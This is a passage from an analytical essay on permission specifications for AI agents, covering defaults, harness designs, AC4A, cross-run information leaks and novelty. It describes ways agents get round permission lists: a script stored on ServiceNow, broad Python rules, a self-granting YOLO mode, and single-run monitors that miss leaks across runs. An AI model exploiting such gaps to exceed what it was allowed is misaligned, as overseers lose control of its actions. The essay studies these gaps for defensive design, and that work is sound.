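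Jajodia and colleagues call a specification complete if every request gets at least one decision, and consistent if no request is both granted and denied. They stress that only the decisions have to be complete, and that the authorizations behind them may have many gaps. The line above would make the office agent's specification complete in this sense. There would be a decision on uploading to the new provider even though nobody had thought about outside providers, but the line could not ensure that the decision was the one the company would have wanted.

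The choice of default can also be easy to overlook. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe an Apache web server setting that fixes the order in which the server evaluates its rules. The server admits a visitor whom no rule mentions if the setting is "deny,allow", but refuses that visitor if an administrator swaps the two words to "allow,deny".

A system can have more than one default. In *Flexible support for multiple access control policies*, Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues (2001) noted that existing models each enforced one policy, usually the closed one, and presented a framework in which different policies coexist. The company could use it to let the office agent read any marketing brochure that nobody has restricted, but refuse any access to payroll files unless someone has approved it.

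### Three verdicts on the archive

Default deny and default permit are both closed-world rules, but they apply to different lists. Default deny treats the list of permissions as complete, so the agent refuses any act that cannot be proved permitted from the specification. Default permit treats the list of prohibitions as complete, so the agent may do anything that cannot be proved forbidden. The open-world reading treats neither list as complete, so it needs a third verdict, "undecided", for acts that cannot be proved either permitted or forbidden.

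| On record about the act | Default deny | Default permit | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A prohibition | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Neither | Refuse | Allow | Undecided |

If both a permission and a prohibition are on record, a conflict rule has to decide first.

If a specification states that every act is either permitted or forbidden, at most one of its two lists, permitted acts and forbidden acts, can be closed. With both closed, any act it doesn't mention would be neither permitted nor forbidden, which contradicts that statement. Reiter's database containing only "Pa or Pb" became inconsistent in the same way when closed.

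Under default deny, the office agent refuses the upload, because no rule permits it.

Under default permit, the agent uploads the archive because no rule forbids it. It could also delete the archive or send it to a competitor, since the specification contains no prohibitions. The list of permitted moves would have no effect, because the agent could make all of those moves without it. Permissions do have an effect under default permit when they create exceptions to prohibitions, as in Governatori and colleagues' example of a building site with a sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". In the office, the list has no prohibitions to make exceptions to. Somebody who writes a list of permissions and no prohibitions probably expects the agent to refuse everything else.

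Under the open-world reading, the upload is undecided. This describes the rules accurately but doesn't tell the agent what to do, so the company has to add a procedure, the obvious one being to ask a person. The procedure has to name someone with the authority to extend the list, who may not be the manager who made the request, set a time limit, and specify what the agent does if nobody answers.

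An agent that asks still needs a default in case nobody answers. While it waits, the archive stays with the old provider, and if Friday passes without a reply, the result is the same as if the agent had refused on Monday. Asking does gain time and may bring in information that the specification lacks.

For this reason, Jajodia and colleagues fault an earlier proposal, based on default logic, for allowing a request to be neither authorized nor denied. A file system has to answer each request when it arrives and has nobody to consult. An agent with several days and a manager who reads email can ask, so a third verdict of "undecided" can be useful to it.

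Even when the agent refuses, it matters whether it reports that the action is forbidden or that no rule covers it. *Legal Gaps and their Logical Forms* proposes a logic with more than two truth values for legal statements, in which "not permitted" and "forbidden" are not equivalent. If the office agent tells the manager that the upload is forbidden, the manager may reasonably drop the matter or look for another provider, whereas if it reports that no rule covers the upload, the manager knows to ask the IT department for one. Under default deny, the agent refuses in both cases, so its designer could easily give both the same error message and hide the difference from the manager.

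The third verdict can also produce too many questions. If an agent asks about every action that is neither permitted nor forbidden, people may start approving its requests without reading them. The specification's author can reduce the number of questions by adding permissions or prohibitions. Under default deny, only added permissions would change what the agent does.

### Why security engineers refuse by default

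The standard argument for default deny comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is that designers should base access on permission and make lack of access the default. Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to a suggestion that E. Glaser made in 1965. Teachers of computer security still use the list, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, the slides for a university course.

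One of the argument's three premises is that the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately. This seems beyond dispute. It applies even more to an agent than to a file system, because the designers have to think about what the agent might do as well as what it might touch. In the office, the overlooked object is the new provider.

Another premise is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal. If somebody forgets to list a store, for example, the agent will not move files there. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a safe situation because whoever needed the access will quickly find that it doesn't work and complain.

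A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. If somebody forgets to forbid file transfers to an outside company, the transfers succeed and nobody has a reason to complain. The designers learn of the omission only if they audit the log or the files turn up somewhere they shouldn't.

Together these premises support refusal as the safer default. Designers will always overlook some cases, and under default deny people notice those cases without having to search for them. Saltzer and Schroeder add that default deny makes designers argue "why objects should be accessible, rather than why they should not", so an object that nobody argued about stays protected.

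The premise about permission lists describes only a tendency. It holds for entries that somebody left out, but default deny doesn't protect against an entry that somebody added by mistake or never removed, which permits an action that should be blocked. For example, the office agent's list of internal stores still contains the old provider's space. If that entry was an error, the agent has been sending files to an outside company for years under default deny, and nobody noticed because every transfer succeeded.

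Whether anyone notices a refusal also depends on who receives it. In 1975 the person refused access was usually the person who wanted the file. If an agent is refused in the middle of a long task, a person may hear of it late or not at all. The agent might skip the archive, finish the rest of its work and mention the omission in the last line of a report. Default deny keeps the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for it only if the refusal reaches somebody who can act on it.

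### When refusing leaves the world in a bad state

Fabio Massacci, a security researcher, argues that the principle also rests on an unstated assumption. By 2012 one revision of the list had renamed fail-safe defaults as "Deny by default", as though the two were the same. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci reconstructs the reasoning for equating them: denied access is a safe state, and a system that works from positive permissions returns to that state when a request fails, so it fails safely.

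The first step is true if the system's purpose is to use information, and Massacci shows that Saltzer and Schroeder had this purpose in mind. They defined access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer, and all but one of the examples in their discussion of principles concern access to information. Suppose that Alice can read some files and asks for more. If the system refuses, by design or through a fault, she can still read what she could before, so her request has made nothing worse.

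Software now also controls heaters, cars and aircraft, where people often request access to override something that is already happening. If the system refuses, that process continues. The software may register a good state even though the person who made the request has lost control. Massacci calls this "deny control" and asks whether anyone can be sure it is safe.

The main example is a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. A denial-of-service attack flooded the system's internet connection with traffic, which left the heaters on but unable to contact their home server. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection, but the attack was still going on, so they kept failing and rebooting until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, the only remedy left was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall.

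The damage in Lappeenranta came from an automatic response to a lost connection, not from a failed permission check, and people with manual access repaired it. Massacci's point about refusal depends on supposing that the heaters' software had rejected manual access and required a command from the home server. The residents then could not have restored their heating while the attack lasted. The case is good evidence that a response can look safe to a programmer and still endanger the people who depend on the machine, but it illustrates refusal only hypothetically. For an actual example, Massacci turns to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots could not regain control from its anti-stall software.

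Refusal is safe when the situation stays as it is while people sort out the permission. Alice loses nothing by a refusal because the files she wanted will still be there tomorrow. A heated building in winter does not meet that condition. Neither does the archive if the old provider deletes its customers' files when a contract ends, because refusing the upload could then destroy it. Massacci draws the line between using information and controlling physical things, but the archive suggests that it lies elsewhere, since the agent there handles only information.

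### What remains of default deny

The cost of waiting can be set against the cost of acting wrongly. Let p be the probability that the company, if somebody asked, would refuse to allow the act. Let H be the harm if the agent does something the company would have refused, and C the cost if it leaves undone something the company would have allowed. Let u be the chance that somebody undoes a wrong act before it causes harm, and r the chance that somebody corrects a wrong refusal before it costs anything. Default deny has the lower expected loss if

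(1 − p) · C · (1 − r) < p · H · (1 − u)

Saltzer and Schroeder in effect argue that r is close to 1, because people notice refusals, and that u is close to 0, because they don't notice unwanted access. The left side is then small for almost any C. Massacci objects that C can be very large and r can be low.

In an invented example of the upload, there is a 10% chance that the company would object to the new provider. The harm from a wrong upload is 100, the harm from losing the archive is 50, and the chance of undoing a wrong upload in time is 10%. On Monday, the chance r that a wrong refusal is corrected before the contract ends is 95%, so the expected loss is 2.25 from refusing and 9 from uploading. Late on Friday, with nobody left in the office, r is 0, and the expected loss from refusing rises to 45 while the loss from uploading stays at 9. Refusing is therefore the better default on Monday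 and uploading is better late on Friday, although the specification, the provider and the archive are the same.

The company is better placed than the agent to do this sum, in advance and for whole classes of action. If the agent did it on Friday evening and acted on the result, its estimates of p and H would be guesses about the very matters its specification leaves out. A list also stops being closed if the agent may override it whenever its own estimate favours acting. The company can set different defaults for different classes of action, as the framework of Jajodia and colleagues allows. Official guidance has offered little help with the choice. Massacci cites a US government catalogue of security measures for control systems that requires each organization to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, but gives no method for choosing.

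The objection does not undermine two of the three premises, that designers will overlook cases and that unwanted access can go unnoticed. Default deny therefore remains the better starting point for acts that are hard to undo, such as sending files outside the company, as long as somebody hears of the refusal in time to deal with it. However, the objection does show that an agent's refusal doesn't guarantee that nothing bad will happen. If an agent's inaction can cause harm, its specification must define what follows a refusal as carefully as what the agent may do: whom the agent tells, by when, and what it does in the meantime.

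Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with the kind of alarmed emergency exit common in shops. People outside cannot come in through the door, but they lose little by walking round to the entrance. People inside may use it only in an emergency, when they might die waiting. The alarm also removes the usual drawback of granting access, since nobody can use the exit without others noticing.

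The office agent already has a modest option of this kind. Its specification lets it copy files between any two internal stores and lists the old provider's space as one of them. So if the company's own stores have room, the agent may copy the archive back into one of them before Friday without new permission. It can refuse the upload to the new provider, report that no rule covers that provider, and leave the decision to the IT department, which can then take until the following week without losing the files. The agent will do this only if somebody has told it that keeping the archive matters more than finishing the move.

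## How are the actions of general agents listed, and what escapes the list?

The office agent can do only a few kinds of things, so its list of permitted actions is short. A general agent takes on many kinds of tasks, including some its specifiers did not foresee. Engineers either give such an agent a much longer list (an enumerated action space) or let it compose its own operations in something like a programming language (an open-ended action space).

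### Typed tools, shells and screens

A language model only produces text, and a program called a harness turns that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents. They ranged from Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 43 typed tools, including one that runs shell commands, to mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines whose only tool was the shell.

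A typed tool is an operation with a name and declared kinds of argument, such as move_file(file, from_store, to_store). The harness first gives the model a list of the tools. The model writes a call, for example to move the budget file from finance to legal. The harness checks that each argument is of the declared kind and applies its rules to decide whether to go ahead, refuse or ask a person. If the call passes, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which writes the next call. If to_store accepts only names on the list of internal stores, the office agent cannot even express a move to the new provider.

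An agent with a shell, a program that runs typed commands, could upload the whole archive in one line, although nobody wrote an upload operation for it. The harness can still apply rules, but only to the text of the command. In OpenAI's Codex, for instance, a rule can allow any command that begins with "git status", which reports the state of a code project. Whoever writes the rule can attach examples of commands that it should and should not match, and the harness tests them when it loads the rule.

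An agent that works through a screen receives a picture or description of a page and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without asking, although the same access required the user's permission in ordinary chat.

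Harnesses also differ in their defaults. By default, Google's Gemini CLI asks the user about each tool call. A harness called Pi runs its built-in tools unconditionally, with all the permissions of the user who started it. According to its documentation, users could easily mistake a partial barrier for a security boundary.

### What the two designs gain and lose

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared the designs on 729 tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating records, across three business platforms. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task for two of the four models tested.

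| Means of acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 32.9% ($0.51) | 39.2% ($0.58) |
| Browser | 72.2% ($3.29) | 79.9% ($3.97) |
| Terminal (shell and files) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| One generic request tool | 73.5% ($0.15) | 79.2% ($0.25) |

The typed tools did badly mainly because they left out things the tasks needed. ServiceNow, one of the platforms, had 83 tools, but 210 of its 330 tasks needed something that none of them offered, such as ordering from the catalogue. On the 444 tasks of kinds that the typed tools could handle, agents using them completed 51.6% with Sonnet and 60.0% with Opus, while agents using the terminal completed 72.7% and 78.8%. Part of the remaining gap came from missing arguments. For example, a tool for creating an incident report might accept a handful of fields where the platform accepts dozens. Bechard and colleagues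 used publicly available toolsets without changing them, so a company that wrote its own could narrow the gap.

The generic tool in the last row lets the agent send any request to the platform's API, the interface through which other programs control the platform. Formally, this is an enumerated action space with one entry, but the tool did as well as the terminal because that entry allows every operation the API offers. The number of entries on a list is therefore a poor measure of how much the list restricts an agent.

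Writing code also helped in a more recent test with robots. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one that writes code and one that calls tools. The coding agent alone solved 96 task instances, and the tool-calling agent alone solved 36. In about a quarter of its 96, the coding agent was lucky, because it had only called a ready-made control policy that happened to succeed in its run and not in the other agent's.

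Typed tools are easier to audit than a shell. Their log is a series of names and arguments, which an auditor can compare with the list line by line. A shell log may contain whole scripts, and the auditor has to work out what each one did. Bechard and colleagues accept this, but say the advantage lasts only while the tools cover the work. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool gave the agent the data it needed, but one let it store a script on the platform. The agent wrote a script to fetch the data and ran it on the server, so the narrow list made its actions harder to audit.

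*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains why it is hard to check a shell command before it runs. The harness can approve a command safely only if it reads the command exactly as the shell will, but refusing safely requires catching anything that might be dangerous, and no single way of reading does both. For example, a command can keep the name of the program it runs in a variable, or contain a second command that the shell runs first. One remedy is to use a strict reading for approvals and a loose one for refusals, but the harness must then ask people about more odd but harmless commands.

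Somebody has to write and maintain typed tools for every platform, while a shell needs no new code for a new platform. A shell still needs rules, though, and rules about commands can express little of what people want. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public files of written instructions for Claude Code and checked whether Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce the security rules in them. The controls could enforce about 4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

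The controls can check commands and file paths but not what the files contain, so they can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but they cannot enforce "Never commit secrets." Other rules depended on circumstances, such as publishing a package only when making a release. Without extra code, the model has to interpret rules like these itself. Yan's search caught only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, so the share for all of them may differ.

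### AC4A, an enforcement system in detail

Rules about commands and tools must be repeated for each way of reaching the same resource. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to resources, such as one month of a calendar, so the same permission applies whether the agent calls an API or opens a web page.

The user grants permissions by picking them on a dashboard, or by describing them in ordinary words and reviewing the formal version that a language model proposes. In a company, supervisors or the legal department could do this instead. The agent cannot grant itself permissions, except in a mode called YOLO, in which a language model adds whatever permission a refused call needs. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

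Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might have years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. For example,

(Year(2026)::Month(June), read)

lets the agent read everything in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(June) means June of every year.

When the agent makes an API call, AC4A intercepts it. A permission function, which the application's developer writes, translates the call into the permissions it needs. For each action, AC4A then subtracts the granted permissions from the need one at a time. If the agent holds permissions H₁ to Hₖ for that action, the steps are

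R₀ = {Need}

Rᵢ = the union of difference(n, Hᵢ) over all n in Rᵢ₋₁

and the call goes ahead only if Rₖ is empty for every action it needs. In a demonstration, the user had granted read access to June 2026. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July, because subtracting June from July leaves July. It also blocked the agent from creating an event on 29 June, because the user had granted no permission to create anything.

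API calls are therefore denied by default, provided that the permission function requires some permission. The developer decides what the function requires for unmapped kinds of call, and Sharma and Grossman suggest a broad permission. Web page content, by contrast, is visible by default. A configuration file lists the protected parts of a page, and AC4A hides only the listed parts that the agent has no permission for. If a calendar site adds a panel of upcoming appointments, the agent may see it until somebody updates the file.

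Sharma and Grossman promise only that AC4A enforces the permissions it receives, and even this depends on code that the application's developer writes. If a permission function reports that a call reads January when it really reads up to the middle of February, AC4A allows the call with a permission for January alone. Enforcement also depends on the difference function, which should return the part of a need that a granted permission doesn't cover. Sharma and Grossman consider it sound as long as it never returns anything outside the original need, but that condition is too weak. A function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and a single read permission would then allow the agent to read everything. The function must also never leave out any uncovered part of the need.

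A list of permissions does not limit everything an agent can infer or do later. An agent allowed to read only this week's calendar can see that a meeting repeats weekly and infer part of next week's. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent given permission to change one event could later delete another event on the same day.

A permission can also grow after it is granted. Permission for a day covers anything the developer later adds beneath that day in the tree, which saves the user from granting it again. Suppose the company puts its file stores in such a tree and lets the office agent create files in Store(?), meaning any store. If the IT department later adds the new provider's space to the tree so that staff can browse it, the agent is immediately allowed to upload the archive there, although nobody decided that it should be.

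Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, but did not measure how often the mappings between calls and permissions are wrong. They consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's biggest practical limitation. Michael and Roesner, who work at the same university, reviewed 21 permission systems and judged AC4A one of the two that came closest to combining little work for users, a formal specification and predictable enforcement. They also noted that it lacks a concrete formal definition of its resource types, and that the developers' functions could use AI, which would make enforcement less predictable. None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

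### One entry that admits everything

A rule for shell commands often matches only the beginning of the command. In Claude Code, the rule Bash(python:*) allows every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. Because such a program can delete files, connect to other machines or start other programs, the rule permits almost as much as allowing every command.

Rules like this are common, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python and 5% allow any command, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. In the second,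 about half of them did, which is roughly 24% of all active users.

These users probably weren't careless, since a coding agent constantly runs Python with slightly different commands, and a narrower rule would have interrupted them repeatedly. Anthropic published the figures to explain why an automated check would now replace most approval requests. When that check is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because a command that matched one would skip the check.

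Typed tools can have the same weakness. The agent that stored a script on ServiceNow used a tool on its list, and the generic request tool was the only entry on its list. Whoever writes a list can look for such entries by checking what each argument may contain. An argument that names a store is limited to a known set, while one that holds a script allows anything the scripting language can do.

One way to tighten a list is to remove an entry and see whether the agent can still do its task. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this test to the permissions that a coding project's rules request. A language model first splits the rules into separate permissions, each for one operation on one target, such as reading a certain file, running the copying program scp or connecting to a certain machine. The test can find permissions that the task doesn't need. But it would keep a permission to run Python if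 the task needs Python, no matter what else that permission allows.

Another way is to limit what any program can reach. Bechard and colleagues found that, in the runs they analysed, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls on ServiceNow used curl, a program that sends web requests. An agent that may use curl can call the whole API, and they expect that an agent without it would write a short script to send the same requests. They recommend restricting the agent's account and running the agent in a container that can connect only to the one platform. The agent may then run any Python program, but the program can reach only what the account and container allow. Their test system did not yet work this way.

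### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

A list can fail even when every entry is narrow. Suppose the office agent may email managers the average salary of a team, but never one person's salary. On Monday it reports an average of 50,000 for a team of ten. One person then leaves, and on Friday it reports 49,000 for the other nine. Anyone who has both emails can work out that the person who left earned 10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = 59,000. The list permits each email, but together they reveal a salary the agent was not allowed to disclose.

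A check that keeps a record of earlier emails could catch this. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with a calendar agent whose user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-30B, went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permitted on its own. It still went over in 20 of 60 runs when a guard compared each action with the agent's declared purpose. A guard that kept a running total prevented every breach and blocked none of the harmless control runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never went over the limit, even without a guard.

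Their main result concerns a failure that does not show in any single run. For example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user is free at the same times, but the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but if the reason the user is busy determines which slot the assistant offers, a colleague who knows this can learn about the interview from the offer.

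Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the request and other non-sensitive inputs, hi is the private calendar, and D picks out the part of the calendar that the assistant may share, namely the free and busy times. The assistant sends obs, and α picks out the parts of it that matter, such as the offered slot. In words, if two runs have the same request and the same free times, the assistant must offer the same slot.

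A single run always satisfies this condition, because it agrees with itself. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't raise any alarm, so it misses every violation, however capable it is. Nine language models acting as judges behaved much as the theorem predicts. When they saw the steps one at a time, eight never objected in 30 trials and the other objected in three. When they saw both runs together, eight objected every time, and Llama-4-Maverick objected in 17 of 30 trials.

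The result leaves several remedies open. A company can accept false alarms. It can also compare runs afterwards, although this gives only statistical evidence if the assistant chooses among free slots at random. Or it can give the assistant only the free and busy times, so that the choice cannot depend on anything else. It is unclear how often agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues looked for such leaks in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none.

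### Can anyone prove in advance that an agent is safe?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, that fixed lists of permissions are bound to fail. They base this view on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

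Suppose a verifier could determine, for any agent, whether the agent would ever attempt a forbidden action. Take any program M and input w, and build an agent that ignores all instructions and simulates M running on w. If the simulation stops, the agent deletes the system's root directory, which is forbidden. If it never stops, the agent does nothing else. The verifier's result for this agent would therefore show whether M stops on w. No procedure can determine that for every M and w, so the verifier cannot exist.

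The proof is sound for agents that can compute without limit, but it establishes less than Shi and colleagues conclude from it. It rules out a verifier that is right about every agent, but not one that proves some agents safe and returns "unknown" for the rest. Real agents also usually run under limits on time or cost, although predicting what they will do within those limits may still be impractical.

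More importantly, a harness that checks each action doesn't need to predict anything. The agent tries to delete the root directory only if the simulation stops, and the harness then blocks the attempt because deletion is not on the list. The forbidden action doesn't happen whether or not the simulation stops, so the proof doesn't support the survey's claim that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

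Shi and colleagues have a separate objection to checking one step at a time. A harmless-looking command that lists files may set up a later one that deletes them all, and they argue that foreseeing this would require predicting the whole run. But the harness also checks the deletion when the agent attempts it. The objection works only if no later step is forbidden in itself, as with the salary averages, and in that case a record of what the agent has already sent is enough.

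They also note that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarize meeting notes or to find password-reset links. This weakness of permission lists arises because the permission is broad, and it would remain even if every agent were predictable.

Undecidability does matter if the harness checks a program by reading its code, because no checker can tell, for every Python program, whether it will ever delete a file. A sandbox avoids this problem by confining the program as it runs and blocking the deletion when the program attempts it. Even for an agent that composes its own operations, somebody can then list the files it may open and the machines it may connect to. However, the entries on that list are less directly related to what the company cares about. If the office agent uploads the archive from a sandbox, the sandbox can check the address of the receiving machine, but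 somebody still has to decide whether that machine counts as an internal store.

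## What happens when a task falls outside the specification?

A task can introduce a new instance, a new category or a new operation, and a specification read under the closed-world assumption detects some of these better than others. A sandbox that accepts only approved machines will block the new provider's machine because it is new, but other novelties go undetected.

A new instance is an unlisted thing of a familiar kind. If the IT department creates a store for the marketing team, the office agent's check doesn't find its name on the list and blocks the move. The block is a nuisance, but people can see it and fix it by adding the name.

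A new category is a kind of thing for which the specification has no concept. Storage that the company rents but another firm runs may be one. The check again finds no match, but it would also find none for a misspelled name, so the result doesn't show that a concept is missing. Somebody may then just add the name to the list, which could be how the old provider's space got there. If the new thing matches a listed kind, the check doesn't detect that it is new.

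A new operation is a way of acting that nobody listed. The harness detects one when the agent calls it by name. But if uploading is not listed, an agent with only typed tools cannot attempt an upload, and its log may contain no sign that the task needed one. An agent that may run Python can do the upload under the existing entry for running Python, so the harness does not detect a new operation.

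### A pedestrian whom the software never classified as one

Software with a fixed set of categories can also fail on something familiar if it keeps choosing the wrong category. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed such a failure second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

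The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its category. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Three gaps in the design mattered here. When an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new. An object classed as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal. The software might still predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

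| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
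| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Each time the software changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was moving. When the category briefly stayed the same, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but by 1.2 seconds that plan was impossible.

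The category "other" allowed for unknown objects, so classification was in effect open-world. The prediction step then made a closed-world assumption about movement by treating any object with no known goal as one that would stay put.

This case was foreseeable. According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators for such encounters. However, the software had no goal for jaywalkers.

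The failure of categories was one of several causes, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs.

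The braking rules were a separate problem. Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber was worried about false alarms. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limit, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

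The changing categories therefore used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds of warning, and the braking rules used up most of the rest. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber reran the crash with the new version, it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version had other improvements too, so the rerun doesn't show how much handling categories differently helped.

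### Actions an agent does not know it has

Uber's software could brake and steer, but misjudged what was in front of it. An agent can also understand its situation but lack the action it needs. The standard model of decision-making over time, the Markov decision process, excludes this case. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Algorithms can learn near-optimal behaviour without being given the probabilities or the rewards, but the agent must already know every action available to it.

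Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop the assumption that the agent knows all its actions from the start. Their agent starts with some of the actions and knows that there may be others. It also has an action called "explore", which leaves the state as it was but may reveal a new action. A function D(j, t) gives the probability that exploring succeeds on the t-th try in a given state, when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries have failed.

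How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out, while someone looking for a mathematical proof may grow less hopeful with each failure. For random trials in a fixed space, the probability stays constant.

What decides whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally is the sum of these probabilities for a single undiscovered action:

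D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm learns near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee such behaviour, even when given the number of actions and the size of the best reward.

Their example of the impossible case has one state and one missing action, with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the agent has still found nothing after t tries is

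(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

which always stays above one half. After 99 tries it is 50.5%, and further effort hardly helps. Had the probability of success been 1/(t + 1), the sum would be infinite, and the probability of having found nothing after 99 tries would be 1%. Speed matters as well. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in polynomial time, which is that the sum of the first T probabilities must grow at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of T.

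URMAX also needs a rule for when to stop exploring. It explores each state until the probabilities of success on each try add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is a bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. If it has found nothing new by then, it never explores that state again. With one state, a 5% probability of success per try and δ = 5%, that takes 88 tries. From then on the agent treats its list of actions as complete, which is a closed-world assumption with a known probability of error. The office agent's list has no known probability of error because nobody recorded how hard its author looked for missing operations.

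The calculation requires knowing D, and nobody knows D for a company's software. The model also assumes that exploring cannot change the state, which fits an agent that reads a provider's manual better than one that tries commands on live files. More importantly for a specification, the model has rewards but no permissions. An agent may take any useful action it discovers, so the theorems describe when an agent can discover that it is able to upload the archive, but not whether it is allowed to.

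### Noticing a change and knowing what it permits

Research on open-world learning deals with agents whose knowledge suddenly goes out of date. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent with expertise that works acceptably in some range of environments. The environment then changes without warning, performance drops, and the agent gets only limited experience of the new conditions. The task is to find out when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. In one example, an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters enters a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and sonar reflections are distorted.

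Langley was writing about SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's levels of novelty as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Some teams built novelty generators, and others built agents to cope with the novelty without knowing what the generators would produce. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), an agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and evaluators scored that signal separately from the change in the agent's results.

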